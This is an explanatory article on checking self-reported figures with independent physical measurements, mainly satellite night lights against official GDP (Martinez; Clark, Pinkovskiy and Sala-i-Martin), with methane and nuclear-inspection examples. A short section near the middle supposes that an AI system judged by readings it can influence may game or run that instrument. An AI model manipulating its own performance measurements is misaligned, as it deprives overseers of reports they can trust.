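# Independent physical measurement as a check on self-reported performance figures

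## Reported figures, physical measurements and what makes them independent

A self-reported figure is a performance number produced or controlled by the party being measured. Governments publish the growth of their own economies, oil and gas companies add up their own emissions, and carmakers submit results from tests they had years to prepare for. The measured party usually knows more about the subject than anyone else, but it also has the most to gain from a flattering number. Its activity often leaves physical traces, however. Economic activity gives off light at night, leaking gas changes the air above a well, and engines produce exhaust. An outsider with the right instrument can measure these traces and compare the results with the reported figure.

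Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared official GDP (gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces) with satellite records of night-time light. The paper estimates that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7. Scientists have measured methane over oil and gas fields from aircraft and satellites, including the purpose-built MethaneSAT, and compared the results with emission inventories, which companies and governments usually calculate by multiplying counts of equipment by standard emission factors. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed their laboratory tests using a defeat device, software that made the emission controls work differently in a test than on the road. Instruments on cars in ordinary traffic exposed the difference.

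How much such a comparison is worth depends on the steps that lead up to it, and on who has a hand in each.

### From the real quantity to the comparison

Suppose a gas field's operator reports a leak of 10 tonnes of methane an hour. The real quantity is the gas escaping from the field's valves, tanks and pipes, and its physical trace is a plume of extra methane that drifts downwind. A satellite instrument splits the sunlight reflected from the ground by wavelength and records its brightness, which is lower at the wavelengths methane absorbs. These brightness values are the signal. Calibration supplies the rule for converting them into an amount of gas, and an analyst combines that amount with the wind speed to estimate the leak in tonnes an hour. Only this final estimate can be compared directly with the operator's figure.

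*Measurement in Science*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes an instrument's indication, which is a state of the instrument such as the digits on a display, from a measurement outcome, which is a claim about the object. Inferring the outcome from the indication takes assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration, so the same indications can support different outcomes under different assumptions. For example, two teams could publish different leak rates from the same unaltered satellite image of the gas field because they used different wind data.

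Calibration has a narrower meaning in the laboratory than it often has outside. *Calibration lab definitions* (2022), a glossary from the International Accreditation Service (IAS), describes its first step as establishing a relation between the known values of measurement standards and the instrument's indications for them. A laboratory can then use that relation to convert an indication into a value. A crew can calibrate a methane instrument this way by releasing gas through a meter at a known rate and recording the instrument's response. No equivalent test exists for estimating GDP from night light, because nobody can produce a known quantity of GDP. Night light is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest, and the rule for converting light to output has to come from fitting light to economic figures that some government published.

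The measured party can interfere near the start of the chain without any access to the instrument. The operator of the gas field could shut down its leakiest compressor on the morning of the satellite's pass. This would reduce the real leak, so the reading would be correct but a poor guide to the other days of the year. A government could put up street lights to look prosperous. Money and Banking's *Illuminating GDP* raises that possibility but doubts that the practice is common, since North Korea is dark in satellite images. A defeat device alters the exhaust, which is the trace, during the test.

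Other people can disturb the same links without bad intent. A cattle farm upwind, for example, adds methane that did not come from the field. Taking a measurement can also change the quantity being measured, as when a voltmeter draws enough current to lower the voltage of the battery under test (JCGM 2012, the standard international vocabulary of measurement).

At later stages of the measurement, independence depends on who has access. If the operator owns the sensor on its own fence, its staff can move the sensor, switch it off or delete unfavorable readings. They cannot tamper with a satellite, although clouds can obscure its view and its owner can edit the data. Whoever provides the reference values can influence the calibration, and whoever chooses the wind data can influence the estimate. In the final comparison, both sides can choose which year and which field boundary to use.

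Nuclear inspectors have had to consider nearly all of these links, because they check what states report about their own stocks of uranium and plutonium. The IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) has a model text for its safeguards agreements with states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under it, inspectors may make their own measurements with their own equipment, obtain duplicates of samples, observe the calibration of the plant's instruments and arrange for absolute standards to be used in that calibration. They may also put seals and tamper-indicating devices on containers, but the state must first agree to seals and to permanently installed equipment.

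### Five kinds of independence

A measurement can be independent in any of five senses, and it may be independent in one but not in another. People tend to call a measurement independent when an outsider made it.

*Independent control* means that the measured party cannot alter the instrument, its data or how the data are processed. For example, a regulator could bolt a sealed monitor to a factory chimney and read it over its own network, so that the factory cannot alter the readings. But if the regulator saves money by running the monitor only on Monday mornings, the factory can run its dirtiest process on Tuesdays. The readings will then miss that pollution, even though the regulator still has independent control.

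The regulator in that example lacks *unpredictable observation*, which means that the measured party cannot tell when or where somebody is measuring it. A regulator can also have unpredictability without control. If the factory's own staff run the monitor and the regulator demands the readings for hours that it draws at random afterwards, the factory cannot time its pollution, but it can edit the file before handing it over. In practice, unpredictability comes in degrees. Under the IAEA model text, inspectors give at least 24 hours' notice of routine visits to the more sensitive plants and a week's notice for others, and may make some routine visits without notice by random sampling. But the agency is also supposed to tell the state, whenever practicable, the general periods in which it foresees inspections, including unannounced ones.

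*Unlinked errors* have little to do with access. The mistakes in the measurement must be uncorrelated with the mistakes or distortions in the report. Suppose the operator of the gas field calculates its leak from a list of its valves and a standard emission factor, and a consultancy with no ties to the operator checks the result by repeating the calculation with the same list and factor. If the factor is half of what it should be, both totals will be half of what they should be, and they will agree. The check is close to worthless, even though the consultancy is honest and the operator cannot interfere with its work.

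Night light is a much more independent check. In a VoxEU column about their 2017 paper, Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin point out that weather and the atmosphere distort what satellites see, whereas official statistics suffer from false returns by businesses, bad decisions in statistical offices and sometimes manipulation. The weather does not depend on whether an official inflates a number, so they treat the lights as an "independent referee". They state that their key assumption is that the two sets of errors are unrelated. This is plausible, but the light data alone cannot establish it.

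The same column shows how a measurement with unlinked errors can still lack *independent calibration*, which requires that the rule for converting the signal into an estimate was not fitted to figures supplied by the measured party. The three economists wanted to know whether China had overstated its growth after 2012. To express their estimate as a growth rate, they matched it to the level and trend of official Chinese GDP before 2012. They found that their estimate was never appreciably below the official figure in the later years. This result is informative about any new exaggeration, but much less so about an old one. Suppose that an economy grows by 6 per cent every year and its government always reports 8. A rule fitted to the early reports will translate the light of a 6 per cent year into 8, and will keep doing so in later years. The later estimates and reports will match, but both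 will be 2 percentage points too high.

*Independent interest* means that whoever takes the measurement does not gain from a particular result. In many environmental audit markets, the firm chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied such a market in a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Although the auditors were legally third parties, under the existing system they reported that 7 per cent of industrial plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true share was 59 per cent. When the experiment changed the market so that auditors had reason to report accurately, they reported more truthfully, and the plants in turn cut their pollution.

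A measurer's interest in the result can also push a figure up. A company that sells leak repairs might survey the gas field with its own aircraft, on random days, after calibrating its instrument on metered releases. The operator could not fault the access, timing or calibration, but it could fairly object that the surveyor's next contract depends on finding a large leak. Under the IAEA text, each side bears its own expenses and the agency pays for any additional measuring or sampling that its inspectors request, so the plant under inspection is not the inspectors' client.

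None of the five properties makes a measurement accurate. A broken thermometer that is kept in a locked box and read at random times by someone with no stake in the result may be highly independent and still be wrong by ten degrees.

### Noise and bias

Repeated measurements of the same quantity vary. The JCGM distinguishes random error, which varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, from systematic error, which stays constant or varies predictably. It defines bias as an estimate of the systematic error. In ordinary speech, "bias" often means the systematic error itself, and random error is called "noise". A standard error measures the noise and is roughly the typical distance between an estimate and the value that endless repetition would give.

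In the gas field example, the operator reports 10 tonnes an hour with a standard error of 1, and a satellite pass reads 15 with a standard error of 4. The satellite figure is 5 tonnes an hour, or 50%, higher. Whether that gap means anything depends on how large a gap chance alone would produce. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's terminology entry *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (IUPAC, 2021) defines two results as compatible if the difference between them is smaller than a chosen multiple of the standard uncertainty of that difference. When the errors are uncorrelated, this uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors. Here that gives √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, so the gap is about 1.2 standard errors wide. If the errors are normally distributed, two honest estimates of the same leak would differ by at least that much more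 than one time in five, so this single pass is not grounds for accusing the operator.

If the random errors of the satellite's passes are independent of one another, averaging over several passes divides the satellite's standard error by the square root of the number of passes. In the table, the satellite's average stays at 15 and the operator's figure at 10, and only the number of passes changes.

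| Satellite passes | Satellite's standard error | Standard error of the gap | The 5-tonne gap, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 16 | 1 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

After sixteen passes, chance would produce a gap this wide only about once in 2,500 comparisons. Further passes help less and less, because the operator's own standard error of 1 remains in the combined uncertainty however precise the satellite measurement becomes. That standard error is also self-reported, and claiming a larger one makes a report harder to contradict. If the operator had claimed a standard error of 5 instead of 1, the gap after sixteen passes would be just under one combined standard error, and the operator could describe the satellite data as consistent with its report.

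Averaging does not reduce a bias that every pass shares. The estimated leak rate rises in proportion to the assumed wind speed, since a given plume in a stronger wind implies a faster leak. If the analyst's weather data put the wind a third too high on every pass, a satellite average of 15 tonnes corresponds to a real leak of 11.25 tonnes. Correcting for the wind reduces the satellite's standard error from 1 to 0.75 and shrinks the gap to 1.25. The standard error of the gap is also 1.25, so the discrepancy falls from 3.5 standard errors to one. The scatter of the sixteen readings would not have revealed the error, because all sixteen were wrong in the same direction. Time of day can also bias the average, for example if a satellite always crosses the field at 1:30 p.m. and crews vent after lunch.

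Detecting a shared bias requires a different kind of check, such as releasing gas at a known rate or measuring with a second instrument that has different weaknesses. This is one reason the JCGM distinguishes repeatability, which concerns the same procedure, operators and instrument over a short time, from reproducibility, which involves different places, operators and measuring systems. Sixteen passes by one satellite mostly test repeatability.

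IUPAC notes that positive covariance between two measurements lowers the uncertainty of their difference. Two figures that share errors will therefore tend to be close together, whatever the true value is. An analyst who treats the errors as unrelated will expect much more scatter than appears, and may mistake the closeness for confirmation.

### Why a gap is not yet proof of deceit

The gap between the reported figure and the field measurement may remain after sixteen passes in the right wind, with a second instrument giving the same result. In that case something is wrong with the comparison, but this does not mean that anybody lied.

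The operator may have made an honest error. If the emission factor for a type of valve comes from tests on new valves and the field's valves are twenty years old, the operator can follow the approved method exactly and still underreport emissions.

The reported and measured figures may also describe different things. Any definition of the quantity to be measured has limited detail, and the JCGM calls the resulting uncertainty definitional uncertainty. It treats this as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that quantity. At a gas field, for example, an operator might report 10 tonnes from its working wells while a measurement of the plume finds 15, including 4 from abandoned wells inside the same fence that the operator has no duty to count. Excluding the abandoned wells would reduce the gap from 5 tonnes to 1.

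The two figures may also cover different periods. A field that leaks 9.5 tonnes an hour for eleven months, and 15 in the month when crews empty the pipes for repairs, averages almost exactly 10 over the year. Sixteen passes in the repair month would put the leak at about 15, and both figures would be right. IUPAC gives two explanations for a result that does not fit with others of a supposedly constant quantity. The quantity may have changed, as in this example, or a measurement may be incorrect, for instance because somebody underestimated its uncertainty.

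In 2015, a gap between China's official growth figures and an alternative index quickly led to accusations of lying. Official growth ended the year at 6.8 per cent. Many analysts preferred an index of electricity production, rail freight and bank loans, named after Li Keqiang, who as a provincial party secretary told the American ambassador in 2007 that he relied on those three and that official GDP was "man-made". The index dropped sharply in 2015, and some Wall Street estimates put true growth below 5 or even 3 per cent. The VoxEU column attributes much of the fall to China's move from heavy industry towards services, which need fewer trains. This reduced rail freight and made the index a poorer measure of growth. When the three economists used night light to estimate how much weight each series should have, bank loans received six to eight times as much as freight. Their estimate relied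 on official GDP from before 2012, so it cannot fully vindicate the Chinese statistics, but it greatly weakens the freight figures as evidence of fraud in 2015.

Showing that a gap between reported and measured figures reflects deceit requires evidence about motive or mechanism. Martinez reports that official growth exceeds what night-time lights suggest by a wider margin where the incentive to exaggerate is stronger or the constraints on exaggeration are weaker. Innocent error would be unlikely to produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that any particular country exaggerated. In Gujarat, according to Duflo and colleagues, auditors systematically placed emissions just below the legal standard, where honest measurements would have no reason to cluster. The Volkswagen case was stronger than either because there was evidence of a mechanism, software designed to behave differently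 in a test.

The IAEA model text separates the two questions in its procedure. The technical conclusion of an inspection gives the amount of material unaccounted for in each area over a given period and the limits of accuracy of that amount. Inspectors may look into possible causes, including differences between the shipper's and receiver's records. The agency's governing board considers further steps only if the agency finds that it cannot verify that no diversion has taken place. The board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

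Agreement between reported and measured figures needs the same caution. The single satellite pass over the gas field had a standard error of 4, which was too large to distinguish an honest operator from one that had hidden a third of its leak.

### Where AI systems enter the chain

In the cases so far, people built and aimed the instrument and interpreted its readings. AI systems can take over each of those jobs. A learned model, meaning a statistical model such as a neural network whose rule comes from examples rather than from a programmer, can turn a satellite's signal into an estimate. An AI system can help design a sensor or decide where to point it. It can also be the measured party, when people judge its work by readings it can influence.

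AI can weaken some of the five kinds of independence. A gas operator cannot tamper with a satellite, but that protects the data less if the same AI system prepares the operator's inventory and processes the satellite's images. A model trained to match reported inventories has the same calibration problem as a light index fitted to official GDP, and the problem may be much harder to notice in a network with millions of parameters. If an AI system's reward depends on an instrument's reading, the system has the strongest interest in that reading and may also run the instrument.

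## Night lights as a check on reported GDP

The United States military launched the satellites of its Defense Meteorological Satellite Program (DMSP) to watch clouds. The sensors were sensitive enough to detect clouds by moonlight, so they also picked up street lamps, shop windows and factories, and economists later used the images as a proxy for output. The people who ran the instruments had no stake in other countries' growth figures, and the governments whose figures economists most want to check could not alter the data. Night-light data therefore have independent control and independent interest. Unlinked errors and independent calibration are harder to establish, and most of the dispute about night lights concerns them.

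### What the satellites record

Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, the working paper behind the VoxEU column, describe how the data are produced. A DMSP satellite passes over each place between 65 degrees south and 65 degrees north between 20:30 and 22:00 local time, recording brightness in cells of 30 arcseconds, about one square kilometre at the equator. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, the American weather agency, removes cloud, snow and short-lived lights such as forest fires. It then publishes a map for each year from 1992 to 2013, giving every cell a whole number from 0 to 63. Researchers add up these numbers for a country or province. A province with 10,000 cells at 20 and 1,000 cells at 60 has a total of 260,000. If the total is 273,000 a year later, its light has grown by 5 per cent.

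The DMSP brightness scale, which runs from 0 to 63, misses some changes at both ends. A city centre already at 63 can double its lighting without changing its reading, a problem researchers call top-coding, and a faintly lit village may stay at 0 after it gets its first lamps. Light also spills into neighbouring cells, and water and snow magnify the effect. The series combines data from six satellites, whose sensors age in orbit and record the same city slightly differently. When a much more sensitive satellite took over in 2010, China's measured light jumped for reasons unrelated to its economy.

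A newer American instrument, the Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS), has recorded night light since April 2012. It has finer cells, an onboard reference source for calibration and a much wider brightness range, so city centres no longer reach the top of the scale. It also passes overhead after midnight, when many shops and offices are dark, and its readings are in different units from the DMSP numbers. Simply joining the two series would produce a break around 2013 in every country. The studies discussed below use the DMSP maps, so their light data can run only to 2013.

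### From light to growth

Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, did the most to persuade economists that night-light data are useful. They showed that light and GDP move together, both across countries and over time. The Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 is visible in their images as a change in light.

Their basic method was to regress the logarithm of GDP on the logarithm of light, with a separate constant for every country and every year. Because both variables are logarithms, the coefficient on light is an elasticity, the percentage change in GDP that goes with a one per cent change in light. If the elasticity is 0.3, 10 per cent growth in light predicts about 3 per cent growth in GDP. The country constants account for permanent differences between countries, such as a taste for bright streets, and the year constants account for anything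 that affects all countries at once, such as a change of satellite.

The estimate from light is too noisy to replace official statistics, so Henderson and his co-authors proposed averaging the two, with more weight on the official figure where a country's statistics are good. If a country reports 6 per cent growth, its light implies 3 per cent, and the two are equally reliable, the combined estimate is 4.5 per cent. They found that Myanmar's reported GDP had grown much faster than its light and remarked, without taking the point further, that its rulers "would not be averse to exaggerating GDP growth".

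### Comparing autocracies with democracies

Martinez turned that remark into a worldwide test of whether the same growth in light goes with more growth in reported GDP under authoritarian governments. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the main estimates cover 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. They combine DMSP light data and World Bank GDP data with the Freedom in the World index, in which the American organisation Freedom House rates each country's political rights and civil liberties.

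The regression adds two terms to the one that Henderson and his co-authors used. With L for light and A for the autocracy score, it is

ln GDP = a · ln L + b · A + c · (A × ln L) + country constant + year constant + error.

The coefficient b allows GDP to be higher or lower under autocracy at a given level of light. The coefficient c, on the interaction of autocracy and light, measures how the elasticity changes as a country becomes more authoritarian, and it is used to estimate exaggeration. If the score A is simplified to 0 for a democracy and 1 for an autocracy, the elasticity is a in democracies and a + c in autocracies. If true growth has the same elasticity to light everywhere, democracies report their growth honestly, and autocracies multiply theirs by some factor before publishing it, that factor must be (a + c) / a. With invented coefficients of a = 0.30 and c = 0.105, the autocratic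 elasticity is 0.405, which is 1.35 times the democratic one and matches the exaggeration Martinez estimates.

If an economy grows by 2 per cent a year for 21 years but reports 2.7 per cent, its output rises by 52 per cent while its reported GDP rises by 75 per cent. By the end, reported GDP is about 15 per cent too high, assuming the starting figure was accurate. In a 2022 interview with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez said that only five democracies were among the twenty fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 in official data, compared with ten after his adjustment.

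Martinez's earlier figures were lower. In a working paper that he first circulated in 2017 as *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* and revised in April 2018, he covered 179 countries from 1992 to 2008 and put the factor between 1.15 and 1.3 in the most authoritarian regimes. The later estimate uses more countries and five more years of data, and supersedes the earlier one.

The identifying assumption, which lets the regression separate exaggeration from everything else, is that without manipulation the relation between light and GDP would not depend on how democratic a country is. The lights must be impossible to fake, and a dollar of additional output must also add roughly the same light in a dictatorship as in a democracy, after accounting for the constants and other controls.

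The regression also measures exaggeration only relative to democracies. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that he began with a baseline from democratic countries with reliable data. If democracies also exaggerated their growth by 5 per cent, the baseline would include that exaggeration, and the true overstatement by autocracies would be about 42 per cent instead of 35. The method also cannot detect a government that has always overstated the level of its output by 20 per cent, because in logarithms this adds the same amount every year, and the country constant removes it. It can detect only exaggeration that makes reported GDP diverge from light over time.

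### Evidence that points to manipulation

Reported GDP could rise more for a given increase in night light in autocracies for reasons other than exaggeration, so Martinez's argument depends heavily on the finding that the difference is larger where governments have more motive and freedom to exaggerate. The 2018 draft reports many of the tests behind this finding, using its smaller sample.

The most persuasive of them breaks GDP into its components. In the draft, Martinez found the autocratic excess in investment and government expenditure, but not in private consumption, exports or imports. Governments themselves supply much of the information on public spending and investment, while trading partners keep their own records of what they buy and sell, and household surveys provide some check on consumption. In 2022 he told the Harris School of Public Policy that autocratic governments avoid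 inflating figures that third parties can verify, such as trade.

A fault in the lights data could not easily explain this result. If light were a poorer measure of activity in democracies, or if dictatorships used less light for the same output, that should also distort the relation of light to exports and consumption. But trade is volatile, so a regression could miss a modest excess in exports, and autocracies may really expand through public works such as dams and barracks that add little light. Martinez reports that differences in the composition of GDP do not account for his main result, which makes the public works explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

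A test based on foreign aid follows the same countries before and after their incentives change. The International Development Association (IDA), the part of the World Bank that lends to the poorest countries, offers grants and cheap loans only to countries with incomes below a threshold. A government just under the threshold has a reason to look poor until it becomes ineligible. Among low-income countries that were initially eligible, Martinez found that the autocratic excess appears only after they cross the threshold. A permanent difference in farming or street lighting between dictatorships and democracies would not explain this timing.

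However, crossing the threshold is not random, because it depends on reported income, which is the figure in doubt. The draft also cites Kerner and colleagues (2017), who found signs that countries highly dependent on aid manipulate their income figures around the cut-off. A government that had hidden growth to keep its aid might report it after crossing. Its reported growth would then outpace the growth in its lights for a few years, even though its reported GDP would only be catching up with its true level.

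Martinez also found a larger excess in the year before an election and in years when light suggested low growth. The election result is weaker evidence of false reporting. Governments often spend more before elections, which can raise actual GDP without making the country much brighter. The draft also describes elections in authoritarian states as poor tools of accountability because rulers can manipulate them, and a ruler who cannot lose has less need for a good growth figure. The result for low-growth years has a statistical problem. Some years look bad only because noise lowered the light reading, and in those years GDP will appear too high relative to light under any government. That alone would not produce a difference between regimes, but it could if the noise differed between them.

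As expected, the excess was larger in countries without an elected legislature or executive, in those without a constitutional court, and in those whose central bank did not control monetary policy. It was also larger under civilian dictatorships than under military or royal ones. The excess remained after statistical offices revised their GDP figures. This is evidence against the idea that autocracies merely publish hasty first estimates, because honest estimates should improve as more data arrive.

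In the draft, Martinez also found no autocratic excess among subscribers to the International Monetary Fund (IMF)'s Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of rules on the quality and availability of statistics for countries that want to borrow on international markets. Publishing data under outside rules may make cheating harder, but countries choose whether to subscribe, and a government with honest accounts gives up less by doing so. The result also comes only from the 2018 sample, so it is too weak to show that an IMF standard would make a dishonest government report truthfully.

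### Rival explanations for the difference

Accurately reported GDP can grow faster than night light for several reasons, and each could look like exaggeration if it were more common in autocracies. For example, a better harvest raises GDP without adding light. If dictatorships grew more through farming than democracies did, their elasticity of GDP to light would be higher even if every figure were correct. When a government connects poor villages to the grid, light rises much faster than output, which lowers the elasticity. If democracies do more of this, autocracies will appear to inflate their GDP by comparison.

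In the draft, Martinez tested these and other possible explanations one at a time. Changes in the shares of economic sectors did not explain the difference, nor did urbanisation, access to electricity or the geographic concentration of activity. Measures of initial income and statistical capacity gave no sign that poverty or weak statistical offices explained it either. According to the abstract of the later version, the results are robust to changes in data sources, specification and sample. The controls are only as reliable as their data, some of which, such as the size of the farm sector, come from the same governments whose honesty is in question.

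Faults in the images bias the comparison between regimes in different directions. Top-coding makes recorded light grow too little in places with very bright cities, which raises their measured elasticity of reported GDP to light. Many of these places are rich democracies, so top-coding would narrow the measured difference between regimes and hide some of the exaggeration by autocracies.

Random noise in the light data has the opposite effect and is a more serious threat. Noise in a regression's explanatory variable pulls its coefficient towards zero, roughly multiplying it by the share of the variable's variation that is real. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 under every regime. If 60 per cent of the variation in measured light is real in democracies and 81 per cent in autocracies, the regression will give 0.30 for democracies and 0.405 for autocracies. These are the same estimates that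 suggested 35 per cent exaggeration above, even though no government in this example has exaggerated its GDP. Such a difference is conceivable, because noise from ageing sensors and blurred images makes up a larger share of the measured variation in a rich country whose lights barely change from year to year.

The component test is the best available answer to this objection. Noise in the light data would shrink the coefficients for trade and consumption as well as government spending, so it should produce an autocratic excess in all three. Together, the tests make exaggeration the most plausible explanation for a large part of the gap. The exact 35 per cent figure is less certain, since even a modest difference in noise or electrification between regimes would change it.

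### The same lights and China's growth

The disagreement is sharpest over China. In the 2018 draft, Martinez's adjustment lowered China's total growth between 1992 and 2008 from above 1.2 log points to slightly less than 0.9, which means output multiplied by about 2.5 instead of more than 3.3. The adjustment applies a rule estimated across many countries, so it provides little evidence about what Chinese statisticians did. Clark and colleagues used data from China's provinces and suggested that growth at the end of 2015 may have been higher than the government reported.

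They could not simply compare China's light with its GDP, because changes in the satellites dominate the national yearly light series, and its growth rate is uncorrelated with that of GDP. They therefore compared 27 provinces or groups of provinces from 2004 to 2013, using a constant for each province and one for each year. A new satellite brightens all provinces in the same year, and the year constant removes that shared change. The comparison then shows whether provinces whose light grew faster than average also had faster growth in lending, freight or electricity. Because a more sensitive satellite might affect crowded and rural provinces differently, they also let the effect of each year vary with how urban a province had been in 2004, and the results barely changed.

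Their approach differs from Martinez's in the job it gives to light. He placed light on the right-hand side of the regression as a predictor of GDP. They placed it on the left and used it to decide how much weight each economic indicator deserved. Write y for the logarithm of true income, which nobody observes, and L for measured light. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be indicators such as bank loans or rail freight. The model is

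L = f(y) + e_L

x_k = α_k + β_k · y + e_k for each indicator k,

and the three conditions are

- A0: cov(y, f(y)) ≠ 0
- A1: E(e_L | y) = E(e_k | y) = 0 for every k
- A2: E(e_L · e_k | y) = 0 for every k.

Under condition A0, light has some relation to true income, which can take any shape. Under A1, the errors average to zero at every level of true income. Under A2, the errors are unlinked, so among provinces with the same true income, those with satellite readings that are too bright are no more likely than others to have an overstated indicator.

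Under these conditions, every term that involves an error drops out, so the covariance of light with indicator k is β_k · cov(y, f(y)). The covariance of true income with the same indicator is β_k · var(y), so the ratio of the two covariances is the same for every indicator. Regressing light on all the indicators therefore gives the best weights for predicting true income, multiplied by one unknown constant. Dividing each coefficient by the sum of the coefficients cancels the constant. The coefficients for electricity, freight and loans were 0.153, 0.035 and 0.275, which give weights of 33, 8 and 59 per cent. The Li Keqiang index gives each of them a third.

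Because light is the dependent variable, noise in the images makes the coefficients less precise but does not shrink them as it can in Martinez's regression. The method can therefore tolerate blurring, ageing satellites and an unknown relation between light and income. Violations of A2 are a much more serious problem, and electricity is an obvious possible source. A campaign to install street lamps, for example, would raise light and electricity use by more than income. To see how much this could matter, Clark and colleagues reran the calculation on the extreme assumption that the whole relation between light and electricity came from correlated errors. The electricity coefficient turned sharply negative, the weight on loans rose and predicted growth increased. Bank loans raise a similar worry, since they may finance construction, which could give off more light per unit of output than other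 work. Adding the output of agriculture, industry and services to the regression left the coefficient on loans unchanged.

A government that exaggerates can satisfy A1 and A2 as long as its reported GDP is a linear function of true income, because the constants α and β absorb any fixed addition or multiplication. A government that exaggerates only in bad years would violate A1, because its errors would depend on true income nonlinearly.

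Clark and colleagues then applied the weights to national data for the last quarter of 2015. Official growth was 6.8 per cent, or 6.6 in the logarithmic units the paper uses. The table gives some of their estimates. The Barclays and Bloomberg rows use approximations to those firms' own indicators, with weights derived from the night lights.

| Indicators used | Predicted growth, 2015 Q4 (%) | 95% interval |
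|---|---|---|
| Li Keqiang index, equal weights | 6.3 | none |
| Loans, electricity and freight, weighted by the lights | 8.2 | 7.1 to 9.2 |
| The same three and nominal GDP | 7.2 | 6.7 to 9.2 |
| Bloomberg variables | 5.3 | 4.7 to 8.3 |
| Barclays variables | 4.3 | 3.8 to 7.9 |
| All indicators and their price indices | 8.6 | 7.0 to 10.6 |

The estimates of growth in 2015 range from 4.3 to 8.6 per cent, although all use the same light data. Much depends on loans, which kept growing that year while freight fell. The authors prefer the broader sets of indicators, because a regression with more variables can use the data to determine how much each one matters. They note that the largest set risks overfitting, meaning that it fits accidents of the sample. When they added price indices to the Barclays and Bloomberg variables, both predictions rose to around 8.8 per cent. But the retail price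 index had a large positive coefficient, so faster inflation raised predicted growth. An index meant to strip out price rises should have a negative coefficient, and this one was probably standing in for something else about booming provinces. The light data are strong evidence against the claim that equal weights are best, but they give little support to any particular growth rate for 2015.

### What scaling to official growth removes

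The common constant in the regression is a larger problem for judging whether China exaggerates its growth. Because of it, the lights determine the indicators' relative weights, but not the intercept or how many percentage points of growth a given rise in the combined index represents. Clark and colleagues estimated both by regressing official growth before 2012 on the index, then applied the fitted line to later years.

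This is why the method can't detect a government that adds the same 2 points to growth every year, or one that multiplies growth by a constant factor. Suppose even that the index is perfect and always equals a fixed multiple m of true growth g. If the government multiplies growth by 1.35, the fitted slope is 1.35/m and the prediction is 1.35 · g, exactly the official figure. The table shows the results of several kinds of reporting for a country that grew by 8 per cent on average up to 2012 and by 4 per cent in a later year.

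| How the government reports | Official figure for the later year | Prediction from the scaled index | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honestly throughout | 4 | 4 | Accurate |
| Adds 2 points every year | 6 | 6 | Accurate |
| Multiplies growth by 1.35 every year | 5.4 | 5.4 | Accurate |
| Reports half of every deviation from 8 | 6 | 6 | Accurate |
| Honestly to 2012, then adds 2 points | 6 | 4 | Overstated by 2 |
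| Adds 2 points to 2012, then honestly | 4 | 6 | Understated by 2 |

Better data on lights and other indicators would not reveal constant overstatement or constant smoothing of GDP. The method responds to changes in reporting after the years used for scaling, so if a country returns to accurate reporting, its figures can look understated.

Lombard Street Research, a forecasting firm, calculated Chinese growth with its own price indices and found 2.9 per cent for the last quarter of 2015. When Clark and colleagues applied their scaling procedure to an approximation of the firm's indicator, it predicted 6.8 per cent, close to the official 6.6. They explain in a footnote that the scaling removes any systematic difference in level or volatility between an indicator and official growth. The firm's index was nearly a linear function of the official series, so scaling it produced a figure close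 to the official one.

The headline estimate of 8.2 per cent, 1.6 points above the official figure, should be read the same way. Official growth in 2015 may have been too low, perhaps because the statistics miss part of a growing service sector, a possibility the authors raise. Or the official figures may have been about 2 points too high before 2012 and only 0.4 points too high in 2015. The lights data cannot distinguish these explanations. The title's suggestion that growth may be understated follows only if the official figures were about right, on average, in the years used for scaling.

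Martinez's estimate and the Chinese one are therefore compatible. If China had overstated its growth by a factor of 1.35 every year, Martinez's comparison with democracies could detect it, but a comparison with China's own earlier figures could not. Neither estimate is calibrated on fully independent data. Martinez's baseline is democratic governments' self-reported figures, which is better for checking autocracies. The Chinese estimate relies on figures from the party being checked, as would a model trained to predict official GDP from satellite images.

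The provinces' accounts give one reason to distrust the figures used in the scaling. In the years that Clark and colleagues studied, the provinces' reported GDP added up to an average of 5.6 per cent more than the national total. Many observers attribute this to exaggeration by provincial officials, and the central government evidently does not accept the sum. Even without satellite data, the discrepancy shows that at least one set of Chinese accounts was wrong. It does not prove that the national figure was wrong, since that figure may already correct for the discrepancy.

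### Changes in growth, and signals other than light

In later work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Clark, Dawson and Pinkovskiy (2020) state that none of their methods can identify the true growth rate, and they examine only how growth changes over time. They averaged four indicators of the Chinese economy. Two used night lights to weight their components, and two extracted common movements from many economic series. The researchers also replaced bank loans with a broad measure of the money supply, because loan growth had been too steady to reflect the tightening and loosening of credit outside the banks.

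Their average fell by almost 2 percentage points from the end of 2013 to the end of 2015, about twice the fall in official growth. It then recovered by a little over 1 point, while official growth hardly moved. By the end of 2018 it had fallen by a little over 1 point again, more than double the official decline. So although the earlier paper suggested that growth in 2015 was no lower than reported, the slowdown leading up to it was probably steeper than reported. China's official growth is also unusually smooth compared with other countries'. Together these findings suggest that smoothing is the better-supported complaint about Chinese statistics in these years. The estimated swings depend on scaling to official GDP before 2014, so if official growth was already too smooth then, the real swings were larger than estimated.

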